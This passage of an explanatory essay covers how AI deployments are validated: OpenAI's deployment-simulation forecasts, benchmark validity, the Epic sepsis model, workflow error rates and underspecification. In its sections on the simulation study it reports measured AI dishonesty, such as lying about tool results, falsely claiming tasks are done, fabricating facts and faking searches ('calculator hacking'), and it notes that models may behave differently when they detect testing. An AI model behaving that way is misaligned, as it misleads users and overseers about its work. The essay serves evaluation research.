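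Tunctürk and colleagues studied a system that reads web pages of the European Chemicals Agency and lists the official hazard statements for a substance. Three models read each page, and the system combines their answers by vote. When the researchers assumed that exactly 20% of substances have a single hazard statement, their range for the system's failure probability was 2.6 percentage points wide. Allowing that share to be anywhere from 5% to 35% widened the range to 3.8 points. Most of the uncertainty therefore came from sources other than this share, which is unsurprising in a test with nine substances.

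They chose the 20% themselves rather than taking it from a log. A log would not have helped, because the system is supposed to find the number of hazard statements, which nobody can tell from the request. A profile is usable only if someone can recognise each kind of request when it arrives, for example by its language or by the type of charge in dispute.

Matching the broad kinds of request is not enough if customers word their requests differently from the testers. Zhao cites experiments by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning moved LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The experiments show how much format can matter, but not how often real users choose a format that causes trouble. Zhao therefore wants validators to estimate a second distribution for each kind of request, covering the wordings, layouts and language varieties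 that a particular group of users would use. Having a language model paraphrase the test questions does not provide this distribution, because nobody knows how often customers would write each paraphrase.

Operational records can supply the frequencies of common requests. Rare but serious requests need targeted data collection, and estimates for small groups of users can draw on evidence from larger groups. Privacy rules limit all of this, and user feedback is selective. Zhao judges a finished profile by whether it helps predict what happens in later operation.

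### Correcting for deliberately hard tests

Testers who run hard cases more often than they occur in use can correct for this by weighting each test result by *P*(*x*)/*T*(*x*), where *P*(*x*) is the probability of case *x* in use and *T*(*x*) is its probability in testing. The estimated failure rate in use is the sum of the failures' weights divided by the number of tests.

Suppose that 1% of billing disputes involve two currencies, and that the assistant fails in a fifth of those and in no others. Its failure rate in use is then 0.2%. A representative test of 1,000 conversations would contain about ten two-currency disputes and two failures, too few for a good estimate. If the testers instead make half of the 1,000 conversations two-currency disputes, they will see about 100 failures. They weight each failure by the share of two-currency disputes in use divided by their share in the test,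 which is 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. The estimate is then 100 × 0.02/1,000, which is again 0.2%, but its standard error falls from about 70% of the estimate to about 9%.

This precision depends on the weights. An ordinary dispute in this test has a weight of 1.98, so one unexpected failure there would count as much as 99 failures in two-currency disputes. If two-currency disputes actually make up 3% of use, the true failure rate is 0.6%, but the estimate stays at 0.2%.

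For many of the hardest tests, nobody can calculate weights. A red team looks for any prompt that makes the model misbehave and does not draw its prompts from a known distribution. OpenAI has a set of "Challenging Prompts", taken from past conversations in which its models misbehaved. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that family of models, error rates on these prompts are not representative of average traffic.

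Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to use scores on the hard prompts to forecast how often a model would misbehave in use. For each category of misbehaviour, they fitted a straight line, on logarithmic scales, to the scores of three earlier models and the rates that OpenAI later saw in use. They then used the line to forecast the rate for the next model, GPT-5.4. Three points are very few for fitting a line. In the category of non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 0.0% of the hard prompts, and the forecast was 0.7 violations per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 11.4.

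### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI mainly propose a deployment simulation, in which the developer takes conversations that people had with the previous model and has the new model write the next reply. The simulation needs neither a list of kinds nor weights, and it has five steps.

1. The developer picks user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message and discards the rest.
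2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real service.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the instructions for the model that will grade the replies, and measures how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, the developer runs the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

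The sampled conversations stand in for *P*(*x*), including odd wordings and half-explained problems that a tester would not think of. The model is also less likely to detect that it is being tested, which matters if models behave differently when they do. The fifth step is unusual because most tests before release produce a score that no later observation could contradict, whereas observations after release can show that a forecast of 20 violations per 100,000 replies was wrong.

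Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four successive deployments of the "Thinking" models in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Of the 20 categories they tracked, eleven concern content that OpenAI doesn't want the models to produce, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to have finished a task. A GPT-5 model graded the replies.

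The sample covers ordinary ChatGPT use by people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex, and all use through the programming interface. A company would normally build something like the billing assistant on that interface, so its customers' conversations would not be in the sample. Even a perfect forecast would describe the average ChatGPT user, who mostly asks about things other than bills.

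The simulation also covers only one reply at a time. The earlier replies in each conversation come from the old model, and a user might have written something else after reading the new model's answers. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

### How good the forecasts were

The researchers first tested whether the simulation and the hard prompts could predict if each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common with the new model. They could compare the two methods on nine categories over three changes of model, or 27 cases. In 13 of these, the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the hard prompts in seven (54%). The gap was narrower over all 27 cases, with the simulation correct in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

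Three of the hard prompts' six errors concerned extremism. Every model had an unsafe rate of 0.0% on those prompts, so the test showed no change and the researchers counted it as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation still looks better, but by a smaller margin, scoring nine out of ten against seven for the hard prompts. The extremism cases do show that a fixed set of hard prompts stops being informative once every model passes it.

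The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. Across 60 pairs of category and deployment, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the actual rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 per 100,000.

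A correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it sounds, because some categories are a hundred times as common as others and any forecast that gets this roughly right will correlate strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the published rates allow a comparison with the simplest forecast, that each rate will stay the same as it was with the previous model. On a logarithmic scale, the simulation's forecasts correlate with the actual rates at about 0.88, and the previous model's rates do so at about 0.87.

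The formal test came out the same way. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the counts that OpenAI later observed. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better, and the result gives the hypothesis no support (*p* = 0.66). These are some of the rates behind it, per 100,000 replies:

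| Category | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, as the simulation had forecast almost exactly. Nobody would have learned this from the previous model's rate. But the simulation also forecast that the rate of fabricated facts would halve, but that rate rose. It forecast a steep fall in calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. That rate more than tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

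The researchers point out that the simulation does better on large changes, which matter most. It was more accurate than assuming no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. They attribute this partly to a constant bias in their procedure, which reduces accuracy most when the true rate barely changes. The explanation is reasonable, but a developer deciding on a release can't use it directly, because nobody knows beforehand which categories will change substantially.

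OpenAI registered its first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before it released GPT-5.4. After the release, the team improved the procedure and registered a new set on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the actual rates until the following day, so the second set was made after release but without knowledge of the outcome. After seeing the outcome, the team found two mistakes in the figures used for comparison. One had made the hard prompts look worse than they were. The other was a copying error that gave the previous model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the simulation look better than it should have.

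Williams and colleagues disclose all of this, along with the results at each stage. With the corrected figures, the simulation beat the rates derived from the hard prompts in six of nine categories (*p* = 0.047). They do not call this a confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcome. The forecasts of 6 March, the only ones that OpenAI made entirely before release, did not significantly beat either the hard prompts (*p* = 0.13) or the assumption of no change (*p* = 0.64). The evidence for the method therefore comes mostly from the large changes it caught and from analyses of past releases.

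In one of those analyses, which concerns the search for unknown problems, the team found that its automated audit would have discovered calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. This is only one success, and a fairly easy one, because calculator hacking was fairly common. It is also the only significant new misbehaviour that the team knows of in the period. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found nothing new. If the audit notices every new kind of misbehaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample, as the team assumed, this result rules out new kinds that occur more often than about three times per 100,000 replies.

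### A poor copy of the service, or a changed mix

A forecast can miss because the simulated service differs from the real one, or because people bring different requests to the new model than they brought to the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these by running one more simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered conversations that people had actually had with GPT-5.4. Write *r*(5.4) for its actual rate of some misbehaviour, *r*(5.4→5.4) for the rate in this additional simulation, and *r*(5.4→5.2) for the original forecast from conversations with GPT-5.2. Then

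*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4→5.4) / *r*(5.4)] × [*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4→5.4)]

The numerator and denominator of the first bracket use the same model and conversations, so it differs from 1 only because of the simulated environment. In the second bracket, the environment is the same and only the source of the conversations differs. The two factors multiply, so they can cancel. If a poor environment halves the measured rate and an outdated mix of conversations doubles it, the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

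Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they ran the model on different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since corrected. They found it encouraging that these errors came mainly from the environment, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what people will ask.

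The small effect of the mix supports the premise that tests can resemble use, but only for the situation studied, where one chat model replaced a similar one in the same product a few months later. Rates also shifted while a single model was in service, so the choice of weeks to sample matters. If a new model can do something its predecessor could not, people will start to ask for it, and the old conversations will not contain those requests. The researchers say their results are not evidence of robustness to such changes.

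An agent's environment is much harder to copy. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on files and services that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. They gave the simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

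To check how realistic the simulations were, they showed a GPT-5.4 model the real and the simulated continuation of a task and asked it which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it. A judge that could not tell them apart would pick the simulated one 50% of the time. This is a strong result, but only one model did the judging. The tasks also came from a subset for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code, and an outside customer's systems would rarely be so well documented.

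OpenAI has since changed how it uses the method. In July 2026, it compared a simulation using GPT-5.6 Sol with one using GPT-5.5, with both models answering conversations from GPT-5.5. A bias that affects both simulations equally cancels out. OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that harmful responses about mental health would fall by roughly 40%. It counted a change as significant at the 10% level without correcting for the number of categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories would count as significant by chance.

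OpenAI also measured the error due to the environment before the release, by simulating GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and comparing the result with the real rates. The median error was a factor of 1.2. OpenAI could not fairly compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened, because the procedure had changed too much in the meantime, so the fifth step did not take place for that model. A developer that keeps improving its measurements must also keep the old version running if it wants to learn whether its forecasts were right.

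These forecasts cover only the model, not the whole configuration. In its GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI said that its estimates ignored the other safety layers around the model and that it expected lower rates in the actual service.

### Failures too rare to replay

A representative sample contains few rare failures and may contain none. OpenAI says that in its experiments the method could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing at least one case. If users have a million conversations a day, they would meet that failure about once every ten days.

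Williams and colleagues propose that future versions sample the conversations that seem most likely to cause trouble and then reweight, which could extend the range. This would bring back the need to know the weights, and it would still miss failures that only new kinds of request can trigger. They recommend keeping red teams and other targeted tests for the rare and severe cases.

### What outside validators can do

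The study's best evidence comes from private conversations, which outsiders do not have. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators had given people free access to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, if they agreed to have their chats published. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the final reply in 100,000 of these conversations and compared the rates with those in actual use.

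With WildChat conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.44, against 1.75 with OpenAI's recent conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An outside validator also can't normally read the model's reasoning, which the grader used to detect dishonesty. Without the reasoning, the average error in the misalignment categories was a factor of 3.1 instead of 2.5, although this difference could be due to chance.

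Old public conversations are thus good enough to show roughly which misbehaviours are common and which are rare, but they are a poor basis for claiming that a failure rate is below a set limit. If an outsider measured a rate of 1.2% and was off by a factor of 2.44, the true rate could be 0.5% or 2.9%, which are on opposite sides of a 2.5% limit. A larger sample would narrow the statistical bound around 1.2% but would not correct this error. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models unusually well, since it consists of conversations with ChatGPT, and the study did not test whether public data works for agents.

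The company with the billing assistant is in some ways better placed than a general auditor. It probably has transcripts of past disputes, and it could replay those to the assistant much as OpenAI replays chats. The transcripts would show which charges people dispute and how they describe them. But if human staff handled those disputes, only the first real users will show the company how people write when they know a machine is answering. The company could start with a small group of customers, build the profile from their conversations, and test again before opening the service to the rest.

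## Carrying a validation over to a new use

Suppose the company tests the billing assistant on its own customers' disputes, accepts it and opens it to everyone. Some months later, the assistant has a good record, and a manager proposes that it also handle contract cancellations. The assessors accepted it only for billing disputes. Although the model and the chat window would stay the same, cancellations involve other rules and documents, and a mistake may tie a customer to another year's contract. How much of the earlier evidence still counts depends on what the original test measured and how far its results hold elsewhere.

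### Construct validity and external validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test result is evidence about the thing named in the claim. Psychologists needed the idea because a trait such as personality, unlike height, can't be measured directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces two checks for construct validity to a 1955 psychology paper. Scores on different tests of the same trait should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree less with scores on tests of other traits (discriminant validity).

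In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas to 56 benchmarks by comparing how they rank 53 language models. OR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, did well. The average correlation between its rankings and those of other over-refusal tests was 0.52 to 0.62 higher than its average correlation with tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

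BBQ-accuracy is meant to measure social bias, but its rankings of models are closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests. It uses questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new commercial model. A developer could therefore report progress on bias when the model has only become better at reasoning.

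Benchmark designers often leave open whether a score carries over to a new use. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, while fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. One of its examples is a mathematics test that reuses exam questions written for people without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how a model will handle larger numbers.

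External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, places and tasks. Medicine has long experience with it, because many hospitals use the same formulas to predict disease. A common measure of how well such a formula predicts is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

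*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of formulas for diagnosing ovarian cancer at 17 centres in seven countries. The formulas carried over fairly well, even though tumours were malignant far more often at specialist cancer centres than elsewhere. AUCs were 0.90 to 0.95 at the specialist centres and 0.85 to 0.93 at the others. A formula for predicting deaths from Covid-19 did much worse across 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. In a new group, the researchers would expect an AUC anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87, and actual deaths anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89 times the number predicted.

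An AUC depends only on how the formula orders patients, while the ratio of actual to predicted deaths depends on whether its probabilities are right. Van Calster and colleagues observe that moving a formula to a new place usually harms its probabilities more than its ordering. This matters for the billing assistant because the company's claim about it is a claim about a probability.

A neural network that looked for hip fractures in X-ray images had an AUC of 0.78 on images its developers had held back from training. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture patients who were alike in age, sex, body mass, pain and recent falls, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched patients on factors such as the scanner model and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52. Much of the network's apparent performance had come from circumstances associated with fractures at those hospitals,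 and those associations might not hold at a hospital with different scanners or routines.

### Epic's sepsis model

In the best-documented case in medicine, both kinds of validity failed. In 2018, the health-software company Epic Systems released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection for which early treatment saves lives. The model can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83.

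Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model's scores against the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert level they studied, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those who developed sepsis (1,709 of 2,552). Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly treated with antibiotics, the group for whom an alert would have been most useful.

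In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researchers attribute the model's lower accuracy mainly to how Epic defined sepsis, rather than to differences between Michigan's patients and those in Epic's data. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, while hospitals wanted to know about the cases doctors were missing. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

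Performance also depended on where the model was used. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* summarises outside evaluations of the same version, in which AUCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. It did better than the old version at all four, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. But the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was a score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, even though the model ranks patients well. Some of this difference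 may come from the local adjustment, since each site was in effect running its own version. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital validate the model on its own patients.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, measured the effect of changing only the definition of sepsis. They ran the second version of the model silently at the Mass General Brigham hospitals and compared one set of scores, from 198,494 visits, with three established definitions. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under the one most common in research and 0.85 under the one used for public-health surveillance. Changing the definition made about as much difference as changing the health system did in the other study.

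The first version of Epic's model was a form of logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of patient data, though Epic kept it proprietary. So none of these problems came from the opacity of a huge neural network. A language model can have the same problems, and people use it for many more purposes.

### The argument that general performance is never enough

The doubt that Benthall and Clark raise about general performance rests on five premises.

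1. The application has to meet particular requirements. Whether an answer about a cancellation is correct depends on this company's contracts and customers.
2. The model's training did not include these private particulars.
3. The company does not control the model. A provider can update it or withdraw it, so even performance that the company has measured may not last.
4. The application takes several steps, and errors accumulate from one step to the next.
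5. The people who answer for the application have their own criteria of success, and the provider's guarantees do not address them.

Benthall and Clark conclude that the company needs its own validation, built around the application. They add that good tests of this kind may reduce the need for a large model, because a smaller, more interpretable one may also pass them.

The first and fifth premises are hard to dispute, and they are almost enough to establish the conclusion. Evidence that doesn't address the requirements of a use cannot validate a product for that use, however capable models become. Even a brilliant new employee has to learn the company's cancellation terms before anyone can judge whether he applies them correctly.

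The second premise is weaker because the model doesn't have to learn the terms in training. The company can put them in the prompt or have the retrieval step fetch them. Success then depends largely on how well the model applies unfamiliar documents, a general ability that outsiders can test. The third premise concerns how long a validation lasts, not whether it was originally sound.

A well-founded prior belief in a low failure rate can reduce the testing needed, and good general results could help justify that belief if they predict performance in the new use. Critics of the argument can therefore accept its conclusion and still hold that general performance is useful evidence. Bankers are having a similar dispute about how to validate foundation models, the large general models on which companies build applications.

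### How well benchmarks predict field results

There is good evidence that benchmark scores predict performance on other benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found that models that rank high on tests of knowledge also tend to rank high on tests of reasoning, and that the correlation between the two kinds of test is often as strong as the correlation within each kind. This makes reasoning hard to measure separately, but it supports the idea of a general ability that carries over to new tasks, perhaps including cancellations.

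The pattern is much weaker for safety. Benchmarks that supposedly measure the same thing, such as refusing dangerous requests, often rank models differently, and some correlations between them are close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues caution that safety may depend on the task, the user and the standard applied, so weak agreement need not mean the tests are bad. Still, a good score on one safety test gives the company poor evidence about another. Two of the serious failures on its list, disclosing private information and falsely reporting that a dispute is resolved, are not simply failures of ability.

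Some recent evidence links benchmark scores to performance on real-world questions. *CivWorldBench* (2026) tests how well models forecast developments in simulated worlds. Models' scores on it had correlations of 0.79 to 0.95 with their results on three sets of real-world forecasting questions. These correlations are high, but each comes from only four to six models. With six models, a correlation of 0.79 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.06 to 0.98. Pooling the three comparisons gave a statistically significant correlation of 0.73 (*p* = 0.009). The simulated and real tasks are also closely related, since both are forecasting.

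Results from working services are less encouraging. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examines 28 documented deployments in education, health care and software engineering, and reports that systems with strong benchmark results were often not reliably useful. The 28 cases do not show how common the problem is, because they are not a random sample and failures may attract more attention than successes. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of common-sense tests, describes the relationship between academic scores and practical usefulness as "relatively unmapped".

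Even if the correlation were perfect, and a benchmark ranked six models in exactly the order in which they would perform on cancellations, the best of them might still give seriously wrong advice in 8% of conversations. The ranking would not show this. Benchmarks can help the company choose which model to try, but it has to measure the rate of seriously wrong advice on cancellations to know whether a model meets the 2.5% limit. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) takes a similar middle position, that benchmark scores can support substantial conclusions if someone states and checks the conditions under which each conclusion holds.

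### From a component to a workflow

The cancellation service might work in four steps: identify the contract, find the right terms, calculate the fee and write the answer. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the service succeeds about 66% of the time by Benthall and Clark's calculation, which assumes that errors are independent and never corrected.

If all four steps fail on the same 10% of requests, the service succeeds 90% of the time. If no two steps ever fail on the same request, the failures add up to 40% and the service succeeds 60% of the time. Without repairs, the success rate must lie between these limits, and it is about 66% if errors are independent. If checks also catch and correct half the errors at each step, the rate rises to 0.95⁴, or about 81%. To keep the whole service below a 2.5% failure rate with independent errors and no repairs, each step can fail on only about 0.6%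 of requests.

The 90% may also not hold in service. A tester who examines the fee calculation alone will probably give it the correct terms, but the deployed step receives whatever the previous step found, which may be an expired contract.

The hazard-statement system of Tunctürk and colleagues offers a partial test of the independence assumption. One agent finds a page, another turns it into images, and three models read it and vote. The researchers used saved pages, so they tested only the reading and the vote. They did ten runs for each of nine substances. On the seven substances with more than one hazard statement, GPT-5-mini made no errors in 70 runs, Gemini-2.5-Flash made seven in 69, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B made 30 in 70.

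If the errors of Gemini and Qwen were independent, they should have coincided in about three runs, but they never did. This result is still compatible with independence, and with many other relationships, because all of Gemini's errors came from one of the seven substances and all of Qwen's from three others. If those substances were assigned to each model at random, the two sets would not overlap four times in seven. Errors that never coincide are ideal when models vote, because the other models outvote each error, but they are the worst case when models work in a chain, where any single error spoils the result.

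The vote corrected 36 of the 37 individual errors. The remaining error got through because a server error had removed Gemini's answer, so the other two models had to agree, and one of them omitted a statement. Testing the three models separately could not have revealed this weakness. The vote also did not beat the best model, GPT-5-mini, which made no errors. The researchers calculated that a 5% failure rate in the voting step would largely cancel the system's advantage over Gemini alone. They note that adding more models cannot help when an earlier step passes the same wrong page to all of them.

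### When a person is one of the steps

In many services, the last component is the user, who has to describe the problem and then act on the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of what happens when members of the public ask language models about their health. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario.

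The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and assigned them at random to four groups. Three groups each consulted one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each participant had up to two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
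|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people with a language model chose the right course of action about as often as the control group. They were worse at naming a relevant condition; the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher.

The transcripts show that information was lost both when participants described the scenario and when they used the models' answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, far less often than when they had the full scenario. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the participant's first message left out important details. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were little better than chance at picking out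 the correct ones.

To see whether ordinary tests would have predicted this, Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical licensing exam questions on the same conditions. The exam scores were largely uncorrelated with real users' results, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time. The questions lack construct validity as a test of whether a model helps patients, though they may be a fair test of medical knowledge.

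The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their results for each scenario did not predict how well real people would name conditions, and only weakly predicted how well real people would choose a course of action. A company that plans to run thousands of test conversations with simulated customers could be misled in the same way. Replaying real customers' messages avoids part of this problem, but it does not show whether a customer understands the reply and acts on it.

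The trial's participants only imagined having symptoms, and its models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions and give clearer recommendations. Bean and colleagues expect them to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether users will benefit. The trial does not establish how well people would do with a current model, but it does show that a model can score very high alone while the people using it do poorly, and that only a test with people revealed the difference.

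### The same request in different words

Even within one task, a validation may fail to carry over when a customer phrases a request in a way the testers did not try. In the trial, two participants sent very similar messages describing symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

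In the classic measurement, Sclar and colleagues changed only the prompt formatting and saw LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy vary by up to 76 points. Zhao explains that the prompts contained a few worked examples, and that the choice of format could also change which of two models scored higher. LLaMA-2-13B is now an old and small model, so the 76-point figure should not be applied to current models.

Evidence on newer models is less direct. About half of the 53 models that Desai and colleagues tested came out after October 2024. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format for answering and scoring predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared intended concept did. For example, the rankings from a multiple-choice refusal test were closer to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from refusal tests with free answers. The finding concerns the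 format of a whole test, not the wording of one request, but it means that results from multiple-choice questions may not hold in conversation.

Desai and colleagues also compared their rankings with those of an earlier large study for the three models that both studies tested. The average rank correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks. It was only 0.25 on four others, where a model had to write out an exact label in free text, probably because the earlier study put worked examples in its prompts and the new one did not. With three models, a rank correlation without ties can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1, so these averages are only a hint of how sensitive models are to prompting.

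Repeating the same prompt does not reveal this sensitivity. When Tunctürk and colleagues tested models from 2025, Qwen failed in all ten runs on three substances and in none on the others. The repeated runs made the results look stable, but the errors depended on which page the model was reading. For cancellations, the company would learn more from ten customers' requests in their own words than from one request repeated ten times. It should keep what testers are tempted to tidy up, such as misspellings, missing dates and two questions in one message.

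## What testing from outside can miss in an opaque model

Suppose two versions of the billing assistant have the same low failure rate in the same 10,000 test conversations, and a customer then brings a kind of dispute that the test did not contain. The two versions may handle it differently. To infer from the test that the assistant will behave well, the company has to assume that it handles the new dispute much as it handled the most similar test cases. With an opaque model, the validators have little more than the test results to go on, and these may be consistent with several different ways of behaving in untested cases.

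### Equal scores, different behaviour

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues traced many failures of deployed models to underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, the examples developers keep out of training for testing. Developers can't use the score to tell these models apart, so which one they get depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

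Models that fit the same data equally well can make different predictions. For example, a simple epidemic model has two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the average number of days *D* that a person stays infectious. While almost everybody is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, so early data determine only this difference. The rate is 0.2 a day with β = 0.3 and *D* = 10, and also with β = 0.45 and *D* = 4, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. But the first pair implies that about 30% of the population will be infected at once at the peak, and the second only about 12%. More early data would not show which pair is right. A neural network has millions or billions of unknowns instead of two, so far more combinations of values could fit the same data.

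D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random seed. They also tested 30 copies of BiT, a larger model trained on many more images, varying only the last stage of training. The table shows average accuracy on ordinary and altered images, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
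|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

The copies of ResNet-50 were almost equally accurate on ordinary images, but on pixelated ones their accuracy varied more than 20 times as much. A copy's score on ordinary images gave little indication of how it would do on the altered ones. Underspecification explains these differences between copies, but not the much larger average fall of 56 points on pixelated images. Every copy shared that fall, so the developers could have discovered it by testing any one of them on pixelated images.

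In the same study, the researchers trained ten versions of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. On the four types of camera in the training data, two of the versions gave almost equally accurate probabilities. On a fifth type, which neither had seen, their probabilities were wrong in clearly different ways. A clinic that validated one version on the four familiar types would not have known which kind of error to expect on the fifth.

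### Evidence from language models

The study also tested a hundred versions of BERT, an early language model. They scored between 96.0% and 96.5% at working out whom a pronoun refers to. The researchers measured how closely each version's associations between gender and occupation matched the actual share of women in each occupation. This correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so models with nearly the same score relied on gender to very different degrees.

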